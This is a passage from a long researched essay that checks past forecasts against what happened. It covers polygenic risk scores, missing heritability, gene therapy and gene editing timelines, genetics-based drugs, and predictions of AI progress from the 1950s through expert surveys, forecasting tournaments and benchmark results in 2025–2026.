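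Hingorani (2025) argues in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* that newer scores are hardly better. A score for heart disease published in 2018 identified 11% of future patients, and its 2023 successor identified 14%. Hingorani is a committed critic, and 80% is a demanding standard for a cheap test that people need to take only once. People in the top 5% of the 2023 score have three times the risk of everyone else, but a health service that concentrated on them would miss most future patients, who are in the other 95%.

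### What the forecasters could have known

Geneticists expected strong effects partly because those were the only kind they knew how to find. In the 1990s they mostly looked for disease genes by following an illness through a family, which works only when a single gene has a powerful effect. They found BRCA1 and BRCA2 this way, in families where many women had breast cancer. But Collins told his audience in 1999 that the method was much less suited to finding weaker variants, and that these accounted for more illness in total.

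In the same lecture, Collins discussed hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. The disease looked ideal for genetic screening because it is common, a single mutation causes most cases, and regularly removing blood treats it. But many people with the mutation never become ill, and nobody could predict which ones would, so he concluded that screening would have to wait for more research. Yet a few pages later he gave John 15 tests for illnesses with more complicated causes. Daniel Kahneman's curriculum expert had made the same kind of mistake when he expected to finish in two years despite knowing how long other teams had taken.

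Muin Khoury, of the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also published a warning in reply to the lecture. He wrote that family studies tend to make genes look more dangerous than they are. Researchers choose families in which several people are ill, and these families may share other genes and habits that raise the risk. Newer studies had already shown such overestimates for BRCA1 and for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Reliable estimates would require studies of the general population, which few people were funding. Khoury concluded that health officials would still be unable to set sensible rules for genetic testing in 2010, even if no legal or ethical problems remained by then.

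Khoury stood to gain from this argument, because he was promoting a new network for population studies of this kind. He was also right, and his forecast was easier to check than most of Collins's. But he did not foresee how many variants there would be. He thought there was too little data to estimate the risks, and did not say that the risks themselves would be too small to matter.

### The missing heritability

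Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from inherited differences, and researchers can estimate it by comparing relatives. For type 2 diabetes in people aged 35 to 60, one estimate is 69%. By 2010, geneticists had found variants that explained only a small part of this, and they called the unexplained part the missing heritability.

Collins forecast in 2010 that genetic tests would likely get better at predicting disease "in the next five years". He thought researchers would find rare variants with larger effects as they sequenced whole genomes, and that these would "probably" explain much of the missing heritability.

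The variants known in 2015 still explained less than 20% of the heritability of type 2 diabetes, according to *New insights from monogenic diabetes for "common" type 2 diabetes*. Flannick (2019), in *The Contribution of Low-Frequency and Rare Coding Variation*, describes a large 2016 study that ruled out the idea that many fairly rare variants have strong effects on diabetes. In a later study of about 900,000 people, common variants explained 16.3% of the heritability and less common ones only 1.13%.

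Geneticists located most of the missing heritability about ten years after Collins's deadline. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; online November 2025) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the DNA accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Variants carried on at least 1% of chromosomes accounted for 68 percentage points of this, and rarer ones for the other 20. For type 2 diabetes, the DNA accounted for about two-thirds, but the estimate from relatives was so uncertain that the shortfall could be due to chance.

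Collins was therefore right that whole-genome sequencing would help solve the puzzle, but wrong about the date and mostly wrong about the kind of variant. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* warns that the method behind the 88% figure can count some effects of family environment as genetic, though probably not for traits such as blood counts. Everyone in the main analysis had European ancestry, so the figure may not hold for other people.

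The discovery has not fixed the tests, because a doctor needs to know the effects of individual variants to predict one patient's risk. Wainschtein and colleagues could estimate how much all the variants matter together without knowing what most of them do individually.

### Predictions for 2030

Collins's list from 2000 also had entries for 2030, and he expected health care based on genomics to be the norm by then. He repeated some of his forecasts at a meeting in Lyon, where he predicted an average lifespan of 90 by 2030, according to Progress Educational Trust. Life expectancy in Japan, one of the longest-lived countries, is about 84, so it would have to rise by about six years in the next four to reach 90.

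The genome institute published ten new predictions for 2030 in *Nature* in October 2020. Some are much easier to score than a prediction that something will be "available". For example, the institute predicted that genomic testing will be as routine as a blood count, which anyone could check by counting the tests that hospitals order. But it also said that most of the ten were unlikely to come fully true and that it meant them to encourage ambitious work. A scorer should therefore treat them as goals and not count it as a forecasting error if most fall short.

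With four years left, progress is uneven:

- **Any research laboratory will be able to sequence a complete genome as a matter of routine.** This is the closest to coming true, thanks to the fall in sequencing costs.
- **Scientists will know what every human gene does.** This looks very unlikely, since the main catalogues still disagreed in 2025 about which genes carry instructions for a protein.
- **People of all ancestries will benefit equally.** Researchers have made some progress. About 40% of the people in the diabetes study by Suzuki and colleagues did not have European ancestry, but many other large studies still include few such people or none.
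- **Laboratories will no longer report "variants of uncertain significance".** These are changes in DNA that nobody can yet classify as harmful or harmless, and laboratories still report them. The mistakes that follow can be serious. Hercher told GEN in 2021 about a study in which a significant number of women with such a variant in BRCA1 or BRCA2 had both breasts removed, which suggests that their surgeons had overestimated the danger.

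## What was predicted for gene therapy and gene-based drugs

The insiders also forecast treatments, since genetic tests are of limited use to patients whose disease has no treatment. Some expected gene therapy, which puts working genes into a patient's cells, and others expected ordinary drugs designed to act on proteins that genetics had linked to a disease. Both now exist, but gene therapy came years later, and for far fewer diseases, than its founders expected. The best gene-based drugs treat different illnesses from the three that Francis Collins and his colleagues named first.

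### Promises from 1978 to 2001

In 1978 the biologist David Baltimore described how doctors might cure an inherited blood disease by putting a normal gene into a patient's bone marrow cells. He thought they might try it "within the next five years", according to *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*. In 1980 one doctor, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it on two patients abroad without his university's permission. The treatment didn't help them.

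In September 1990, W. French Anderson, Michael Blaese and Kenneth Culver of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the first approved gene therapy to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old whose immune system barely worked because she lacked an enzyme called ADA. They removed some of her white blood cells, used a virus to add a working ADA gene, and put the cells back. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* records a prediction from about that time that gene therapy would be treating single-gene diseases in less than a decade.

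Anderson became the field's best-known optimist. In Highfield's *How do you define a human being?* (1991), he hoped to replace the laboratory procedure with an injectable virus, so that "millions of people can be treated". Around the start of 1999 he told Time, in *Fixing the Genes*, that gene therapy would revolutionise medicine within 20 years and that "virtually every disease" would have a gene therapy as one of its treatments. In the same article he conceded that there was still no conclusive evidence that gene therapy had worked against any human disease.

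In 1994, Culver testified at a congressional hearing, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published as *Gene Therapy* (1994). He said gene therapy might be the greatest source of health care savings over the next 10 to 20 years, and that successful treatments for diseases such as cystic fibrosis and haemophilia could save $2 billion a year. He was also asking Congress for money. DeSilva, by then healthy and at school, came with him. But she was also taking a drug that supplied the missing enzyme, so no one could tell from her recovery how much the gene therapy had helped.

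Officials at the hearing were more cautious. M.R.C. Greenwood of the White House science office said genetic medicine was a long way from everyday practice. An expert panel agreed the following year. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) found no definite benefit from any of more than 100 approved trials, and accused researchers and their sponsors of "overselling" the results. Six months earlier, Anderson, whose laboratory received much of its funding from a gene therapy company, had told a conference that over 600 patients had enrolled in trials "without any reported or reportable side-effects", according to BioWorld (1995). Yet an official had told Congress in 1994 about a bad reaction in a cystic fibrosis trial.

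The panel gave no date for success, but it mentioned that transplants of bone marrow and other organs had taken more than two decades of frequent failures to become accepted treatments. A reader who applied the same timescale to gene therapy, counting from 1990, would have expected success after 2010, which would have been a better forecast than any the insiders made.

As the genome sequence neared completion, its backers added forecasts:

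- Alan Guttmacher, an adviser at the US genome institute, expected new treatments within five years, especially for common diseases such as cancer, diabetes and atherosclerosis (clogged arteries). He was speaking in Burnside's *Genetic Medicine in the Next Five Years* (1999).
- Collins expected gene therapy to succeed for a few conditions by 2010. By 2040 he expected gene therapies or gene-based drugs for most diseases.
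- Daniel Drell of the US Department of Energy and Anne Adamson of the genome programme's information service at Oak Ridge made a list for 2020. In Human Genome News' *Fast Forward to 2020* (2000), they predicted that gene therapy for single-gene diseases would be "routine and successful", that several hundred diseases would be curable, and that there would be at least six times as many drugs as the 500 or so of 2000.
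- Collins and colleagues expected "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions to be coming on the market by 2020. They gave no date for gene therapy, which they said had suffered "a series of disappointments".

### How late the treatments were

In the summer of 1999, James Wilson, director of the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy institute, predicted that clinical successes would come soon, according to Smaglik in *Genomes and Gene Therapy*. That September, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in one of the institute's trials, died after his immune system reacted violently to the virus that carried the new gene. He had OTC deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood.

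Wilson's prediction still came true within a year, though in Paris, where doctors gave working immune systems to several babies with a disease called SCID-X1. Some of the children then developed leukaemia. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* puts the total at 5 of 20 patients and explains that the new gene had landed next to a gene that can cause cancer. Nelson Wivel of the NIH had described this danger to Congress in 1994, when members asked about altering eggs and sperm.

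European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism. In 2016 they approved one for ADA deficiency, 26 years after DeSilva's treatment. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Kymriah, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack leukaemia, and Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of children.

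| Forecast | Due | What happened | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore: doctors might try gene therapy | 1983 | Unauthorised attempt in 1980, approved trial in 1990 | On time, or 7 years |
| Late 1980s: gene therapy treats single-gene diseases | About 1999 | Clear success in a trial in 2000, European approval in 2012 | 1 year, or 13 |
| Guttmacher: new treatments for common diseases | 2004 | Some cancer drugs by then, a drug for high cholesterol in 2015 | On time for cancer, 11 years for arteries |
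| Collins: gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | Several successes in trials by 2010, US approvals in 2017 and 2019 | On time, or 7 to 9 years |
| Anderson: gene therapy for virtually every disease | 2019 | A few dozen diseases at most by 2026 | At least 7 years |
| Drell and Adamson: several hundred diseases curable | 2020 | Approved gene therapies for six inherited diseases | At least 6 years |
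| Drell and Adamson: six times as many drugs | 2020 | About a quarter of the new drugs needed | At least 6 years |
| Collins and colleagues: designer drugs for three named illnesses | 2020 | Hardly any that came from genome research | At least 6 years |
| Collins: gene-based treatments for most diseases | 2040 | Not yet due | – |

Two of these scores, for the late-1980s forecast and Collins's first one, depend on whether "success" means that a treatment worked in a trial or that doctors could prescribe it. GEN scored Collins's forecast for 2010 by approvals and concluded that it had come true "just a little later than he expected". That is generous, since seven years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast. But Collins had written only that gene therapy would be successful, and by 2010 doctors had used it successfully against two immune diseases and a form of blindness.

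His 2040 forecast looks unlikely if it refers to gene therapy alone, because doctors can treat very few of the thousands of single-gene diseases this way. It is more likely to come true if it includes any drug developed with some help from genetics. In 2021 Sheila Mikhail, who ran the gene therapy company AskBio, told GEN that "a world without genetic disease feels within reach". The drug company Bayer had recently bought AskBio for $2 billion.

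### From a working gene to a treated patient

Researchers could put genes into cells in a dish long before 1990. Treating a patient also requires reaching enough of the right cells and keeping the gene switched on. "There are only three problems in gene therapy," Inder Verma of the Salk Institute told Time, "delivery, delivery and delivery." The first viruses researchers used either entered only dividing cells or provoked a strong immune reaction. By 1999 Wilson was preparing to test a milder one, adeno-associated virus, and Verma was working on a disabled form of HIV. Adeno-associated virus now carries the genes in Luxturna and Zolgensma, and Kymriah uses a virus derived from HIV. These insiders had identified the right tools 18 years before the first American approvals.

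The immune system remained a problem even with better viruses. After one dose, patients make antibodies that usually prevent a second from working, and large doses can be dangerous. Doctors also need many years to discover late effects. *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) shows that safety questions were still open seven years after the drug's approval, although the reports do not prove that the treatment caused the tumours.

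Human trials then take about a decade and come in three phases: a first test of safety in a few people, a test of whether the treatment seems to work, and a large comparison with another treatment or a placebo. A 2021 study by the American trade group BIO followed drugs of all kinds through the 2010s. About 52% passed the first phase, 29% of those passed the second, 58% of those passed the third, and regulators approved 91% of those remaining. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 8%. Approved drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first trial to approval, after several years of laboratory work. Anderson told Time that an ordinary drug takes ten years from concept to product, which was too short.

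Manufacturers also have to grow the viruses in living cells and make every batch the same. *Ultragenyx, after FDA speed bump, lands 1st gene therapy nod* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that Ultragenyx won approval for one gene therapy about a year after another had stalled over manufacturing. The stalled therapy was for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood brain disease that had no treatment. The FDA (2026) approved it in September, 14 months after turning it down.

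The last obstacle is price. Culver expected gene therapy to save money, but he also told Congress that only about ten children a year were born with ADA deficiency in North America, so a company would have very few customers to recover its costs from. When 216 trials were planned or under way, Scientific American's *Gene Therapy* warned that the hardest problems might be economic. Glybera cost about €1 million, and its maker withdrew it in 2017 after selling it for one patient. Zolgensma went on sale at $2.1 million. One treatment at that price can still cost less than a lifetime of care, but an insurer has to pay for it all at once.

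### The drugs that did and did not come

For the number of drugs to grow sixfold from 500 in 2000, companies would have needed to bring out 2,500 new ones in 20 years, or 125 a year. The FDA's drug centre approved about 640, or 32 a year. Drell and Adamson also expected genetically engineered cells or microbes to make most drugs in 2020, but about three-quarters of the new ones were ordinary chemicals.

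Their starting figure was doubtful too, because the United States had already approved more than 1,000 different drugs. They may have been thinking of a well-known estimate from the 1990s that all existing drugs acted on about 500 targets in the body. The genome project revealed thousands of possible new targets, but finding a target is only the first step in developing a drug, and most drug projects fail.

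The date for designer drugs was also too early by the forecasters' own estimates. Collins and colleagues expected researchers to start finding genes for common illnesses in about 2006 to 2008. Developing an approved drug from a new target commonly takes 12 to 15 years, so only the fastest projects could have finished by 2020. Companies did launch important diabetes drugs before then, but these came from older research. One family was derived from a chemical in apple tree bark, and the first drug in another was a copy of a hormone in lizard venom.

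The clearest success was against high cholesterol. In 2003 French researchers found that some families with very high cholesterol had mutations in a gene called PCSK9. Other researchers then found that people whose copies of the gene did not work had low cholesterol and little heart disease. Drugs that block the PCSK9 protein went on sale in 2015, 12 years after the first discovery.

Treating cystic fibrosis took much longer. Collins helped find the gene in 1989, and it soon became a leading target for gene therapy. Trials of the therapy failed, but chemists developed pills that help the faulty protein work. The first reached a small group of patients in 2012, and a combination suitable for about 90% of patients followed in 2019. Orkin and Motulsky had warned in 1995 that enthusiasm for gene therapy could distract researchers from drugs of this kind.

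*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic studies had linked their target to the disease. If a drug without that evidence has an 8% chance of approval, a drug with it has about 21%. A company would then need three independent candidates with genetic evidence, instead of nine without it, for a better than even chance of at least one approval.

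The size of a variant's effect made little difference to this advantage. A variant too weak to predict who will fall ill can still point to a protein that a drug could affect much more strongly than the variant does. The forecasts about drugs may therefore still come true with the help of the thousands of weak variants that made the forecasts about testing wrong.

### Gene editing

None of these forecasts from around 2000 included gene editing, which changes a patient's own DNA at a chosen place. The idea already existed. Wilson told Time about molecules that might repair a faulty gene, but they never became a treatment. In 1994, Wivel told Congress that scientists were "a long, long, long way" from cutting out a defective gene in eggs or sperm and inserting a normal one. In 2012, researchers showed that CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, could cut DNA wherever they chose.

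British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023. It treats sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells. Doctors take out a patient's blood-forming cells, and technicians disable a switch that controls the gene BCL11A. The cells then make the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth, which works well in adults. Genome-wide studies had pointed to BCL11A, and in 2008 Orkin's own laboratory showed what it does. In July the FDA (2026) extended the treatment to children as young as two.

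CRISPR took 11 years to go from the laboratory to approval, while gene therapy with added genes took 22 years from DeSilva's treatment to Glybera's approval. Editing was faster partly because its developers could use what gene therapy researchers had already learned about handling blood-forming cells and running trials. Even specialists underestimated the speed. In *Gene therapy* (2015), the British researchers Mary Collins and Adrian Thrasher predicted that gene editing would enter the clinic within 25 years, but Casgevy was approved eight years later.

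In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment that researchers had designed in about six months for him alone. His disease, CPS1 deficiency, blocks the step in ammonia disposal just before the one that Gelsinger's disease affected. The treatment corrected a single letter of DNA. Tiny droplets of fat, rather than a virus, carried it to his liver, so doctors could safely repeat the dose. He improved, although he will need monitoring for life.

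Companies cannot run a large trial of a treatment that suits only one child. In *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, Jensen (2026) reports a partial solution: a framework for approving treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

Progress Educational Trust reported that Collins had also predicted doctors might be able to alter the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos safely by 2020, although he hoped nobody would do it for a long time. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins from edited embryos and was widely condemned. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure is safe.

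### The right direction and the wrong decade

Defenders of the early forecasts can say that they correctly predicted where the field was heading but were wrong about when it would get there. That is a fair defense of Baltimore, whose plan to add a normal gene to marrow cells became an approved treatment for an inherited blood disease in Europe in 2019. It is also a fair defense of Wilson and Verma, who backed the right viruses. The field is speeding up. By the autumn of 2026, American regulators had also approved a gene therapy for hearing loss, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy*.

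Anderson's forecast is harder to defend as right but early. He expected gene therapy for virtually every disease, but so far it has mostly helped people with rare inherited disorders or blood cancers. Time's article opened with a trial in which all 16 heart patients improved after injections of a gene that makes blood vessels grow. The trial had no comparison group, and when other doctors later tested a similar treatment against a placebo, they found no benefit. Gene therapy for common heart disease may still come, but nothing since 1999 suggests that it is merely delayed.

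The defence also needs a limit on how late a forecast can be. If a 20-year forecast can be a decade or two late and still count as basically right, it would take 40 years to prove it wrong. The parents of a child with a fatal disease, or an investor in a company with five years of money left, needed the forecast to get the decade right.

Drell and Adamson were much too hopeful about medicine but much too cautious about sequencing, so they did not simply prefer early dates. On the same page as their predictions about cures, they guessed that scientists would have sequenced "perhaps 1000 complete genomes" of different organisms by 2020. Public databases held well over 10,000 complete bacterial genomes by then. Sequencing depended mainly on machines that engineers could keep improving, while each new treatment had to go through years of tests in patients, and most failed.

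## How AI forecasts whose dates have passed turned out

People who predicted dates for advances in AI have also erred in both directions. The field's founders expected human-level machines decades too soon. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, while several company leaders have overestimated how quickly it would take over people's work. Many of the best-known forecasts can't be scored yet because their dates haven't passed and the events they predict haven't happened.

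### The founders

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon is better known for writing in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the original and found that Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and some face-to-face services. Simon may therefore not have had a fully human-level machine in mind, but 1980 was still much too early.

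Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that forecast failed in 1997. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much bolder forecast to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and his denial is believable because the article contains careless errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

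I. J. Good, whose 1959 forecast was unusually precise, kept moving his date. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far smarter than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had slipped 16 years in eight years, twice as fast as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates did.

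Other computer scientists gave later dates. In a 1972 survey, 67 of them in Britain and America estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right, since no computer had reached that level by 2022, but the respondents were not asked how confident they were.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one of the few dated forecasts from the period that came true. He wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two". Two years earlier he had suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job. The neural networks that eventually performed these tasks fit that description fairly well. The philosopher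 Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to human-level AI. Muehlhauser judges this critique largely correct, but AI researchers hardly answered it.

Such forecasts nearly disappeared from print after about 1973. Muehlhauser's collection has only three dated forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The 1980s AI boom was mostly in expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In 1984, senior researchers publicly warned that inflated hopes could end in an "AI winter". The field's reputation for promising human-level AI too soon therefore comes mainly from forecasts that a few people made over about fifteen years.

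### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away on 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for superhuman AI, or for something short of human level, he used that date unchanged.

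Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had nothing to add. They also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

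Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their data had no column for expertise. They used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, counted as both expert and non-expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post of the same title and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

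Armstrong then counted again by occupation and found that experts did differ from other people. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, twice the 27% share for other AI researchers. The share was 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. One likely reason is that people who already think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection could bring median dates forward by around two decades, and that the tendency to publish early dates more readily than late ones adds less than another decade.

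The evidence that forecasters habitually place AI twenty years away is weak. AI Impacts found some sign of this habit but little evidence that a bias causes it. Muehlhauser adds that the people who collected the predictions had ties to one of the futurist circles that supplied many of them, and that collectors with different ties might have found quite different forecasts. Some twenty-year forecasts could also still prove right, since one made in 2012 was for 2032.

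### Asking the researchers

Surveys reduce the problem of who chooses to speak up, because the organisers decide whom to ask. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's correction, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times, according to its *FAQ*. It asks when unaided machines will be able to outperform people at every task. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median answer in 2016, from 259 people, was 2061. In 2022, when 738 people took part, it was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell to 2047 in October 2023, when 2,778 people took part.

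The expected wait had fallen from 38 years to 24 in a single year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical, so new wording can't explain the drop. The organisers also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but the release of ChatGPT between the surveys probably mattered more. The researchers' dates were not very firm. When the organisers asked in 2023 when all occupations would be fully automatable, the median answer was 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job.

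Nobody can score those dates yet, but the surveys also covered smaller milestones. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. Their forecast for mathematics was much further off. Over 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 AI agents at OpenAI produced a computer-checked solution to one of them, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If the chance had been the same every year, a median of 2054 would have implied about a 4% chance of a solution by then.

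Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and is more bullish on AI than most, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. On a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that this would happen by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Armstrong and Sotala had warned about such forecasts because they thought people could estimate how long a known quantity of hard work would take, but not when somebody would have a new idea. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict this.

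### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented test of AI forecasts comes from a tournament that began in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and others superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

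| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress on all four questions, but advances in large language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for the superforecasters, which suggests that knowing the field helped. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

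These forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts had forecast 60 times as much and the superforecasters 32 times as much. Across the scored questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

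Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from hearing the news sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024. That same summer, a new model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. An earlier group, whose forecasts Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley commissioned in August 2021, had missed the same jump. They expected 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%.

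Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within his range. These are only two results, but they show that an expert could correct a large error within a year when a test gave prompt feedback, whereas Simon and Minsky had to wait decades for feedback on their forecasts.

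### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, some forecasters had caught up with the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom had a few years' experience in AI. Half the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so as a group they were among the most bullish forecasters.

| Measure, end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
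|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
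| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though they were a little easier to make than they seem, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey and it immediately raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The forecasters did worse on a danger rating. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did.

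A separate panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public expected slower progress. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, and AI reached 53% a year before the deadline.

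The panel's spring 2026 survey asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people take to do software tasks, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Todd says models reached three hours in April.

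Scoring these forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. A forecast for the end of 2026 is proved too slow as soon as AI beats it, but one that was too fast can't be proved wrong until January 2027. The 2054 date for a great mathematical problem has the same flaw, because it could be scored by now only if it was too late. The 2025 results avoid this problem because every question in the table came due at the same time.

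### Radiologists, cars and code

The forecasts that expected progress too soon are mostly public statements by famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and had graded five of them by September. The only correct one was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about computer code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

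One in five is too low to be a fair success rate for insiders, because widely publicized predictions tend to be extreme. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has a better record. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, its writers count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. However, they are grading their own predictions, which look only a year ahead.

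Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. That narrower claim was partly right, since programs match specialists at finding some diseases in scans. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton was an insider in AI, but his failed advice was about radiology, where he was an outsider.

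Makers of self-driving cars gave dates for their own products and still missed them. In 2016 Ford promised to produce large numbers of cars without steering wheels for ride services in 2021, but Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, closed in 2022. Musk said in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with a few cars in one city and an employee in each. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came closer when he said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, about three years late.

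Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. By September AI was writing 90% of the code on some teams at Anthropic, his company, but not among programmers in general. He did not specify whose code he meant, and there is no agreed count of the world's code to check the forecast against.

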